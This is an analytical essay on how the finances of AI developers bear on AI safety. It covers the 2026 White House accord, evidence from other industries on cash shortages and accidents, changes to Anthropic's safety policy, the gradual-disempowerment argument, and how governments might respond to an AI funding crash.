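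On September 29, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It recommends that each company have internal controls that track what its models can do and whether they are aligned, a dedicated team to manage those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). The companies that signed already had several of these measures in place.

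Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties, though it mentions that later laws might require its measures. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race in the model. It does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, so each developer would still gain as much as before by speeding up. But if every developer increased its safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the probability of a catastrophe would still fall from 75% to about 54%, even though developers would also put more compute into capability research. With the same amount of safety work and a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4%. The model cannot be used to judge how well the accord's audits would work, so it does not show that they are useless.

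Poor returns might make a stronger agreement easier to reach. A company that can no longer afford to race would gain if its rivals slowed down too, and The Conversation questioned in a headline whether the September appeal was "a safety pause or a strategic retreat". But a company that signed for that reason might want to leave once it had money again. In Gan's baseline, developers that slowed to the best common pace would accept a month's delay for each 0.25% reduction in hazard, although each would privately want a reduction of about 8.3% in return. A voluntary limit on speed would therefore be unlikely to last unless the companies could check on one another and somebody could enforce it.

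## Judging what financial pressure does to safety work

Gan's model of racing fixes safety research at 5% of each developer's compute, but a real developer that runs short of money can change that share. In theory, money troubles could make a company either more careful or less careful. Most studies of other industries find modestly more accidents when companies are short of cash.

### Reasons to take more care or less

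A company's owners can lose only what they have invested. If the company is close to failing, they have little left to lose, so they may prefer a gamble that the owners of a healthy company would refuse.

Suppose a developer owes lenders $10 billion and can either finish testing a new model or release it now. Releasing it now has a 25% chance of adding $12 billion to the company's value and a 75% chance of causing an accident that removes $6 billion, lowering the company's value by $1.5 billion on average. The table shows what is left for the owners after paying the lenders, in billions of dollars.

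| | Company's value if it waits | Owners' share if it waits | Owners' average share if it releases now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy company | 30 | 20 | 18.5 |
| Struggling company | 8 | 0 | 2.5 |

The healthy company's owners do better by waiting. If the struggling company waits, its lenders take the whole $8 billion and its owners get nothing, so the owners gain from a release even though it makes the company worth less on average.

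Safety work is also easy to cut. Cohn and Wardlaw point out in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) that the benefits of safety work arrive slowly and are hard to measure, because serious accidents are rare. A developer that cancels a monitoring project saves money immediately and may see no harm for years.

But safety can also raise profits. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) notes that an airline with fewer accidents may pay lower insurance premiums and wages, and charge higher fares. A developer that sells to banks and hospitals might protect the testing that persuades them to buy, even while cutting other things. A shortage of money may also force managers to run a company more efficiently, which could reduce accidents.

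### Evidence from airlines, factories and mines

Rose studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin in the previous year, so that the cost of an accident could not explain the low profit. She also allowed for differences such as flight length and the airline's experience. When the margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, the accident rate was about 7.4% lower. For a typical airline of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

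This estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect was larger and more precisely estimated when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. That makes it less likely that profits and safety are linked simply because good managers produce both.

The link was strongest for small airlines, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents at large ones. She suggests that regulators may supervise large airlines more closely, or that large airlines can raise money more easily. A leading AI developer can raise a lot of money but faces far fewer binding safety rules than an airline does, so it isn't obvious which group it resembles.

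Peter Madsen found a different pattern in a later study of 133 US airlines and their 915 accidents from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU, where he taught, the risk was highest when an airline was very close to its financial target, and fell by about 7% for every 10% that results moved above or below it. Madsen thinks people take risks to reach a goal that is within reach, often without realising it. If AI developers behave the same way, the most dangerous time might be just before a funding round or a results announcement, rather than after they have given up hope of meeting their targets.

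Cohn and Wardlaw studied injuries in many industries using a government survey of US workplaces from 2002 to 2009. When a company's ratio of debt to assets was one standard deviation higher, its injury rate the following year was higher by about 5.6% of the average rate.

Companies with a lot of debt may be unusual in other ways, so Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed some companies' cash flow but not others': a 2004 tax break on foreign profits, the start of the 2007–08 financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price. Injuries generally moved in the opposite direction to cash flow. By their estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduces injuries by 8.4–11.9%. Companies weren't assigned to these events at random, so a hidden cause could still explain the results, but it would have to produce the same pattern in three unrelated cases.

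Cohn and Wardlaw also discuss a 2003 study by Filer and Golbe that seems to contradict theirs. In that study, companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. But its sample was small, and it measured safety by the violations inspectors found rather than by injuries. A company may cut safety spending in ways that inspectors don't notice. An AI developer could likewise keep every published commitment while putting less effort into each test.

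Profitable companies can also neglect safety to save money. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. US investigators partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve, though BP was very profitable at the time. Lenders can create similar pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplaces became less safe after companies broke their loan conditions, which gives lenders more control over how a company is run.

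Safety can also worsen when business is good. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, a study of US metal mines, found that injuries and safety violations rose substantially when world metal prices went up. Stopping work for safety costs a mine more when each tonne of ore is worth more. But injuries fell when a mine received extra cash without a change in the value of its output.

This suggests that a financing crash could be particularly bad for safety work at AI developers, because it would cut their cash without reducing customers' demand for computing. Slow adoption also reduces cash, but it leaves idle chips that safety researchers could use. Strong demand can threaten safety work too. While Anthropic was renting extra chips at a premium in the third quarter of 2026, any chips it used for safety tests could instead have served customers or reduced the number it had to rent.

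These studies are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. An airline with a negative margin is probably short of cash, whereas an AI developer can lose billions a year and still have plenty of cash from investors.

### Accidents that everyone pays for

The people airlines and factories injure are mostly their own customers and workers, who can switch airlines or demand higher pay. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company was worth 6.1% less for each standard deviation increase in its injury rate. They could not prove that the injuries caused the difference, but the link gives owners a reason to care about safety.

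Most victims of an AI catastrophe would never have bought anything from the developer. They could sue the developer afterwards if courts still worked, but it could not pay more than it owned. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it has too little money to pay for the harm it might cause.

Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 2% to 1%. Its expected value to society is $10 billion (0.01 × $1 trillion). The hypothetical developer from the first section is worth $120 billion, so its owners can lose no more than that, and the measure is worth only $1.2 billion to them. If a crash halves the company's value, the measure is worth $0.6 billion to them.

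The crash therefore matters for measures that cost between $0.6 billion and $1.2 billion, which the owners would have paid for before it but not after. Measures that cost between $1.2 billion and $10 billion would benefit society, but the owners would not have paid for them even before the crash. For the largest catastrophes, making developers richer would close only a small part of the gap between what owners would pay for and what would benefit society.

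Owners and managers also have non-financial reasons to be careful. A catastrophe could kill them too, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%. A fall in the share price would not reduce his desire to survive, although it might change what he thinks his company can afford.

Insurance could make a developer's precautions depend less on its own finances, because an insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to demand safety measures. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that this could work particularly well for catastrophic harm to outsiders, where ordinary market pressure is weak. Trout thinks insurers are unlikely to play this role unless governments require insurance, preferably from a specialised insurer that covers a few large developers. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, though it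 did not fund the research.

The worst cases may be uninsurable. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### When customers pay for safety

Businesses will pay for a safer model if a model's faults cost them money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one developer supplies several competing businesses. In one example, travel agencies use a chatbot that might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

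The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a price with each business. The businesses can add their own safety training before they compete for consumers. More training data reduces a business's cost per sale:

$$\text{cost per sale} = a + \frac{b}{n^{\beta}}$$

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how expensive faults are, *n* is the effective amount of safety data, and β measures how quickly training removes faults. If β is 0.5, quadrupling *n* halves the cost of faults.

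Competition generally makes businesses invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profit, because a business with lower costs can take sales from its rivals. A developer may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit of its work.

Suppose extra safety training would cost a developer $6 million and save ten travel agencies $1 million each. If the developer had to spend the money before negotiating with the agencies, and they then agreed to pay only half of what they saved, it would receive $5 million and lose $1 million. Expecting this loss, the developer would not do the training, even though the total benefit of $10 million exceeds the cost. If thin margins reduced its share to a fifth, it would receive only $2 million and have even less reason to do the training, although the agencies would value safety as much as before.

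Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risk. The agencies know roughly how often a chatbot gives bad advice and what each mistake costs, so they can decide how much to pay for a safer one. They cannot do this for a disaster that has never happened and would mostly harm other people. Customer demand may still help indirectly, because some of the training customers pay for, such as teaching a model to refuse to help with misconduct, also makes misuse harder.

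### What AI developers have disclosed and changed

AI developers rarely publish what they spend on safety, and the amount would be hard to define. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count the cost as either safety research or product development. Gan assumed the 5% figure for a model rather than measuring it. Safety spending is hard to measure in other industries too. Cohn and Wardlaw report that companies generally do not track what they spend on workplace safety.

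Safety commitments are easier to track. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models. Most such efforts are voluntary, so a company can usually weaken its framework without breaking the law.

Anthropic has changed its Responsible Scaling Policy several times. According to the blog post *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the October 2024 version replaced some numerical thresholds with descriptions that were harder to check. SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in response. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, and replaced it with nonbinding goals, regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside review.

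A shortage of money does not explain this, because Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month at a valuation of $380 billion. The blog post points out that the company was worth more each time it loosened the policy. That resembles the mines, where safety got worse as output became more valuable. But Anthropic's valuation was rising through almost the whole period, so a change at almost any time would have coincided with an increase. Anthropic may also have loosened the policy because it feared falling behind competitors. Mowshowitz takes its share-sale filing to mean that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

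Also in February, Anthropic refused to lift a restriction that barred the US government from using its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded by saying he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the models. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases, according to Nolan. The company was willing to lose sales over a principle, but it could easily afford to. Neither decision is good evidence of what Anthropic would do if it were running out of cash.

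In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also says that misaligned models could undermine its safety research and that its ability to measure alignment may decline. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk section at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing for Meta's share sale.

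Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so a long list is not evidence of careful behaviour. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. Anthropic has some commercial reason to do so. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told investors its position on safety could provoke "disproportionate regulatory action".

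Anthropic's structure might protect safety work if investors wanted to cut it. Anthropic says its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally choose a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. He also sees the trust as a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Nobody has yet seen how the trust would act in a financial crisis.

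A better test of Anthropic's commitments may come from its amended filing of November 2. Rijo reports that the company expected it might "imminently" meet its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, which would trigger extra safety rules. On November 10 the company said it had met the definition, based on what it expects of future models. It must now follow those rules or explain why it changed them, while public shareholders watch its costs.

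Nobody has shown that a shortage of money caused any AI developer to reduce its safety work in 2025 or 2026. The developer with the most detailed public accounts had plenty of cash, so such an effect would be unlikely to appear in its record. The evidence that a poorer developer would be less careful still comes mainly from other industries.

### Signs that a shortfall has reached safety work

Each of the following changes could mean that a developer is saving money on safety, but each could also have an innocent cause.

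| Sign | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Safety research loses a larger share of its staff or compute than other research | The company has moved the work into its product teams |
| Tests before a release take less time | Automated tests have become faster |
| More customers get access to hacking or biology skills that the company had restricted | Its safeguards have improved |
| The company loosens a safety threshold just before a model would reach it | New evidence shows that the threshold was in the wrong place |
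| Outside evaluators get less time or information | The company is worried about leaks |
| The company gives up insurance for serious accidents | Insurers no longer offer it |

Comparing a struggling developer with well-funded rivals helps separate these explanations, much as Cohn and Wardlaw compared companies that lost cash with similar ones that did not. Suppose a struggling developer cuts its testing period from eight weeks to five, while its well-funded rivals cut theirs from eight to seven. Faster tests or stronger competition could explain the one week that all of them cut. The other two weeks are a better estimate of the money shortage's effect than the full three, as long as nothing else changed only at the struggling developer.

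## Testing gradual disempowerment

A developer could do its safety work perfectly and still contribute to gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues argued in January 2025 that people could collectively lose influence over the economy, the state and culture even if every AI system followed its instructions. AI would have to replace people in a very large number of roles for this to happen, so poor returns might seem more likely to weaken this argument than the others.

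### Why institutions look after people

The argument begins with two ways people influence economies, states and cultures. They do so deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and they also have influence because institutions need their work. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than deliberate influence, and that people underestimate it because nobody has seen a society without it. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour. Consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and most people depend on pay from work to buy things.

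States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Even a dictator has to keep the loyalty of his soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments funded mainly by oil revenue need their people less. They can buy the support of the army and the elite, and have less reason to listen to everyone else.

Culture depends on people too. An ideology that ruined the communities that held it usually died out with them, which limited the harm it could do. That limit would disappear if AI systems could create ideas and spread them among themselves.

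The next step is that AI replaces workers, officials and the people who produce culture, so institutions need people less. A company with no staff can't face a strike. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to educate its citizens or give them a say. Elections might continue, but politicians would depend on AI to draft laws and explain them.

Losses of human influence in one area then spread to others. Companies that gain financially from replacing people can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising. Attempts to help can also move the problem somewhere else. If a government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people depend less on employers but more on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

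In the milder outcome, people get richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to meet basic needs.

An obvious objection is that workers replaced by earlier machines found other jobs. In *Workforce in motion*, a projection by the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that the US could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces, though about 11 million workers might still have to change occupation. Much of the growth would be in healthcare, construction and management, and the first two involve a lot of physical work that a language model cannot do.

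Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI differs from earlier machines. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to decide which sum to do. AI may be able to do both. If AI could also do the new jobs better and more cheaply than people, employers would have little reason to hire people for them. The disagreement is mainly about how much AI will eventually be able to do, which a ten-year projection cannot settle.

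### Four pressures to adopt AI

Different conditions would weaken each of the four pressures that Kulveit and colleagues expect to make firms replace people.

| Pressure | What would weaken it |
|---|---|
| Competition from firms that let AI decide | AI that decides badly, or costs more than the speed is worth |
| The ease of adding AI workers | Scarce or expensive compute |
| Lighter regulation of software than of employment | New taxes or rules on AI |
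| Less investment in human skills | Doubts about whether machines will take over the tasks |

A developer's losses weaken these pressures only if they lead to higher prices, worse models or less available compute. The pressure on skills is a partial exception, because it depends on what people expect AI to do. A student choosing a degree in 2026 has to guess what AI will do in 2030. If a stock market crash convinced students that AI was a fad, more of them might train for work that AI threatens, even if the models were as good as before.

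These pressures depend on adopter gain, not developer profit, so thin margins could speed up the replacement of people. But developer profit does matter to some of the later steps. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companies have an incentive to oppose regulation to protect their future profits, and a company with no prospect of profit has less to spend on lobbying. Governments also can't fund themselves by taxing AI developers' profits if competition has eliminated those profits. They could instead tax the firms that use AI, provided those firms didn't pass all of the gain on to their customers. With thin margins, workers might therefore be replaced sooner, but governments might depend on ordinary taxpayers for longer.

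### When subsidies end

Some of today's automation may exist only because investors are paying for part of it. Suppose an insurer can use people or AI to summarise claim files and to investigate suspicious claims. Each task costs $60 when a person does it. The AI's developer at first charges less than its costs, then runs out of money for subsidies and raises its prices to cover those costs.

| | Summarising a file | Investigating a claim |
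|---|---|---|
| Human labour | $60 | $60 |
| AI, subsidised price | $6 | $50 |
| Insurer's gain from using AI | $54 | $10 |
| AI, full price | $15 | $120 |
| Insurer's gain from using AI | $45 | −$60 |

While the subsidies last, the developer loses $9 on every summary and $70 on every investigation. When they end, the price of AI rises by a factor of about 2.5 for both tasks. The insurer keeps using AI for summaries, because it still saves three-quarters of the cost of labour, but gives the investigations back to people, because AI now costs twice as much as they do. Which work returns to people therefore depends on whether the full price of AI is above the cost of labour, not on how much the price rose.

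The insurer might not switch back even then. Suppose it investigates 1,000 claims a year, so returning to human investigators would save $60,000 a year. Recruiting and training them would cost $90,000. If the insurer expects AI's price to halve after a year, the saving will last only for that year, and keeping the AI will be cheaper. The longer the subsidies last, the more former investigators will have retired or found other work, and the more it will cost to replace them.

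There is little sign that prices overall are far below cost. Anthropic made an adjusted profit in the third quarter of 2026 after paying for research as well as for serving customers. Some heavily used subscriptions could still be subsidised, and other developers may be in a different position.

Price already matters to the companies that use AI. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026*, which summarises McKinsey's annual survey, reports that operating costs are limiting the use of AI at several companies, although most organisations plan to invest more. If AI prices rose generally, companies would probably end some projects, starting with those that bring in the least.

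### What better models do to the sums

A more capable AI can change an employer's decision even if the price stays the same. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index began. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

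Suppose a project costs $100 when a freelancer does it. An AI attempt costs $10, checking the result costs $20, and the client hires the freelancer whenever the AI fails. If *p* is the AI's success rate, the expected cost of trying AI first is

$$10 + 20 + (1 - p) \times 100$$

| Success rate | Expected cost of trying AI first |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | $127.50 |
| 21% | $109.00 |
| 41.3% | $88.70 |

With these invented costs, trying AI first saves money once it succeeds more than 30% of the time. A client would have had no reason to use the best agent of October 2025, or even the two that scored 21%, but would save about $11 a project with Claude Fable 5.2. A small further improvement can therefore greatly increase how much work goes to AI.

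The index covers only work that people can do remotely, and a freelance project usually has a clear brief and a definite end. Many jobs also involve deciding what needs doing, dealing with colleagues and taking responsibility for mistakes. A score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI could replace 41.3% of workers, or even of freelancers.

The gradual disempowerment argument would lose its main premise if AI capabilities fell short. If models stopped at their present level, employers could still automate a good deal as they learned to use them, and more as compute got cheaper. But institutions would still need people for everything the models could not do. The argument allows for progress in small steps, but it requires that progress to continue until AI is competitive in almost every role.

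### Adoption and jobs so far

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. The share that had rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to a chart of the bureau's data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculates that an average of 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI over the six latest surveys, compared with 21–24% of those with fewer than 50.

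Comparisons with earlier years are difficult because the bureau has changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and the share rose immediately when it began asking about any business function. On October 19, 2026, it replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because of an executive order, so a jump in the next results might come from the new wording.

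US employees seem to be using AI as a new tool more than handing their jobs over to it. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), which reports a Gallup survey, found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16% used it daily. Frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort.

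Firms gain less from AI than their staff's reports might suggest. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, eight in ten respondents say AI has made them more productive. ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap* reports that only 37% say it has contributed to their organisation's operating profit, the same share as a year earlier. People may overestimate how much time they save, or spend it on work that brings in no money. Firms might also have to pass the gain to customers because of competition, so they could have good reason to use AI even if it doesn't make them more profitable.

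Employers report hardly any effect on jobs. In a Census survey that ended in February 2026, 95.7% of businesses reported that AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% on average. Both surveys predate the strongest current models, so they are better evidence about the past than about 2027.

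Total employment may also be the wrong measure. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the non-profit RAISE US. The US has about 1.5 million, or roughly 4.5%, fewer white-collar jobs than it would if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the white-collar decline to companies hiring fewer people rather than laying people off. If AI leads an employer not to create a job, the employer might not think of that as AI reducing employment.

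The report names AI only as a possible cause. Higher interest rates could have had the same effect, and companies that hired too many people during the pandemic may have needed fewer afterwards. The timing also suggests that AI is not the whole explanation. The decline had already begun by September 2023, when only 3.7% of businesses were using AI to produce goods or services, according to Tabarrok's figures.

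RAISE US also has a stake in the subject, since it exists to help workers adapt to AI. Its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3–8% below its recent average in industries that use a lot of AI, but hardly changed across the wider economy. *The Solution to the AI Catch-22* (Sperling and Waldman, 2026) cites Stanford economists who found that the gap in hiring between senior and junior workers had "widened steadily" over the past year. This fits the prediction that firms will invest less in human skills, though weak hiring in those industries could have other causes. If weak junior hiring continues, there will be fewer experienced people to take work back when AI's price rises.

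None of these figures measures influence directly. A firm that uses a chatbot to tidy its emails counts as an adopter, just like one that lets AI choose whom to hire. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and what share of GDP goes to AI rather than to labour or ordinary capital.

Steady wages would not be strong evidence against them either. In a simplified model in their paper, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do every task. This is a reason not to be too reassured by the employment surveys, but it also means hardly any result from today's labour market could count against the theory. The best evidence against it would be a long period in which AI became much more capable and people kept finding paid work.

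### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes each loss of influence worse but none that would slow it down. In their account, people seem to watch as their jobs and governments are taken from them. But English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–1812, rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American screenwriters' union has already demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the people whose work AI now threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were.

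Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government can control how companies deploy AI. If some countries limited how much AI replaced people, disempowerment might not reach the global scale that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

"Gradual Disempowerment" partly anticipates this objection. Rules that keep people in charge mean giving up some of what AI could produce, and the larger that loss, the more companies gain by getting around the rules. A country that kept such rules while others abandoned them might fall behind economically and militarily, so the strongest economies could end up being those where people had the least influence. A government with AI surveillance might also detect a protest and stop it before it grew.

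How strong this answer is depends on how much adopters gain. The executives' forecast of 1.4% over three years would, if it continued, amount to about 5% after ten years. A country could forgo that without losing its place in the world. If AI instead raised a rival's annual growth from 2% to 7%, the rival's economy would be about 61% larger after ten years than it would have been at the old rate:

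$$\left(\frac{1.07}{1.02}\right)^{10} \approx 1.61$$

Few governments would accept falling that far behind. The argument is therefore stronger when adopters gain more from AI, even if every developer is losing money, because larger gains speed up the replacement of people and make AI harder to refuse.

Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect and that a government that suppresses a revolt may emerge stronger. Jedlička also concedes that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them. The criticism is therefore more convincing against the idea that people would gradually become disempowered without a fight than against the idea that they might eventually become disempowered.

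What the resisters ask for also matters. According to Irwin and Brown, Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, wants the government to use revenue from AI-driven productivity to create jobs in care, education and public services rather than rely on cash payments. These jobs would preserve some of the influence that comes from being needed, since teachers and carers can strike. But the jobs would still depend on the government's willingness to fund them.

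### Governments and companions

Governments could automate much of their work even if AI were a commercial failure. Kulveit and colleagues list competition with other states, lower administrative costs and tighter control as reasons to do so. Software that a ruler really controls does not take bribes, build its own power base or refuse an order for reasons of conscience. A government could run an open-weight model on its own computers, and it might tolerate mistakes that would drive away a company's customers.

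If most private employers still relied on human labour, however, the government would still need people to work and pay taxes. Automating the police and the civil service would remove the protection people get from officials who can refuse orders, but a general strike could still bring the country to a halt. People would have the least protection in a country whose government gets most of its revenue from oil. Its rulers already have little need for taxpayers, and AI could reduce their need for soldiers and officials. That could be a disaster for the country's people without being a global catastrophe.

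Companionship needs even less money. People can get unlimited patience and affection from an AI, and Kulveit and colleagues note that a growing number describe leading models as close friends. Models that run on a consumer graphics chip are good enough for conversation, so someone could keep an AI friend after its developer went bankrupt.

Jedlička describes a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children became attached within days to robots in their homes, though the robots could not speak. The children also turned to the robots for comfort when separated from their mothers. There is no conclusive evidence yet on whether AI replaces human relationships in the long run. Jedlička expects AI to divide people, with some defending the systems they are attached to and others resisting them as a threat to their freedom.

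AI friends matter to the argument because friends influence what people believe and whether they join with others to defend their interests, even though an AI friend does not take away anybody's job or vote. Commercial pressure could make this worse, since a company that charges for companionship gains when its users find it hard to stop. Someone who runs a free model at home does not have that problem unless the developer trained the model to keep people talking.

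## Judging how governments would respond to a crash

Governments could offset much of the effect of a funding cut by paying for AI themselves, or add to it by restricting developers. If a state replaces the lost money in the first year, most of a three-year delay disappears. A strict law can slow even a developer that has plenty of cash.

### What happened after earlier crashes

Funding for AI research has fallen sharply twice before, in periods known as AI winters. In Britain, a critical 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the government to end its support for AI research at all but a few universities. In the US, the defence research agency DARPA cancelled a contract worth about $3 million a year for speech-recognition research at Carnegie Mellon University.

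The second winter involved much more money. DARPA spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing programme between 1983 and 1993, but cut its AI work sharply from 1987. That year, ordinary desktop computers became good enough to replace the specialised machines that AI companies sold, and an industry worth about half a billion dollars collapsed.

Both AI winters happened mainly because AI systems were not capable enough. Governments were the main funders, and they made the winters worse when they lost faith in the research. Private investors now fund most AI development, and the models already do work that people pay for. Some research continued through the winters. In 1989 a small group at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten digits, using methods that today's developers still build on. But experiments at the frontier now cost billions of dollars a year, so a few enthusiasts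 could not keep frontier research moving in the same way.

The telecommunications crash is a closer match for a financing crash. In the five years after 1996, American companies invested more than $500 billion, mostly borrowed, in cables and other equipment. WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002 with $107 billion in assets, and the government did not rescue it. Investors bought a controlling stake in Global Crossing, which owned a worldwide fibre network, for $250 million, and the cables kept carrying traffic.

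In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*, Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University points out that fibre-optic cable stayed useful for decades, whereas AI chips lose most of their economic value within a few years. He doubts that newcomers with cheap three-year-old chips could challenge the technology giants. But if dangerous AI is close, a few years of cheap compute could be enough to build it, even without challenging the giants. If it is fifteen years away, the chips from this boom will be scrap by then, though some of the buildings and power lines will still be useful.

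Weapons programmes show how much a state will pay for technology that has no customers. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion between 1942 and 1945, and at its peak took about 0.4% of US GDP. The same share of today's US GDP of about $32 trillion would be $128 billion a year. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that the country's nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years. The table compares these sums with spending on AI.

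| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four AI developers, maximum total | 0.8 |
| OpenAI's commitments for computing in 2026 | 50 |
| US nuclear forces, average per year | 95 |
| A programme with the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, per year | 128 |
| Capital investment by five large technology companies in 2026 | 795 |

A determined government could therefore keep one or two frontier developers going, but probably not the whole industry. That could be enough to produce a single misaligned system, but would do much less to keep cheap models spreading through the economy. The Manhattan Project's leaders also had the urgency of a world war and knew what they wanted to build. A government considering an AI programme after a crash would have to believe in a technology that investors had just abandoned.

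### Public money for AI in 2025 and 2026

The US government has so far bought AI on a small scale. In summer 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, each worth up to $200 million. Together, the four contracts would have paid for less than six days of OpenAI's computing in 2026. Governments can also be unreliable customers. President Trump, for example, told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

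The government has also shown interest in owning part of the industry. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of Intel, a struggling chipmaker, for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that in June Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the government might take stakes. He described the idea as making the public partners in the AI revolution (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). Deutscher's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026) reports that OpenAI could give the government 5% of its shares. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House as of early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

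Donated shares would give the government a financial interest in OpenAI's success, although they would not be a rescue because they would bring the company no money. If the government owned 5% of a company worth $1 trillion, a crash that halved the share price would cost it $25 billion on paper. That stake would give it a new reason to support the company and to hesitate over rules that might reduce the company's value.

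In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a "backstop" for the company's borrowing, then withdrew the remark within a day. Trump's adviser David Sacks replied that there would be no federal bailout, because the US had at least five major developers and others would take the place of any that failed. For the same reason, one bankruptcy would do little to reduce the danger from AI. Sacks's argument would not apply if all five were in trouble.

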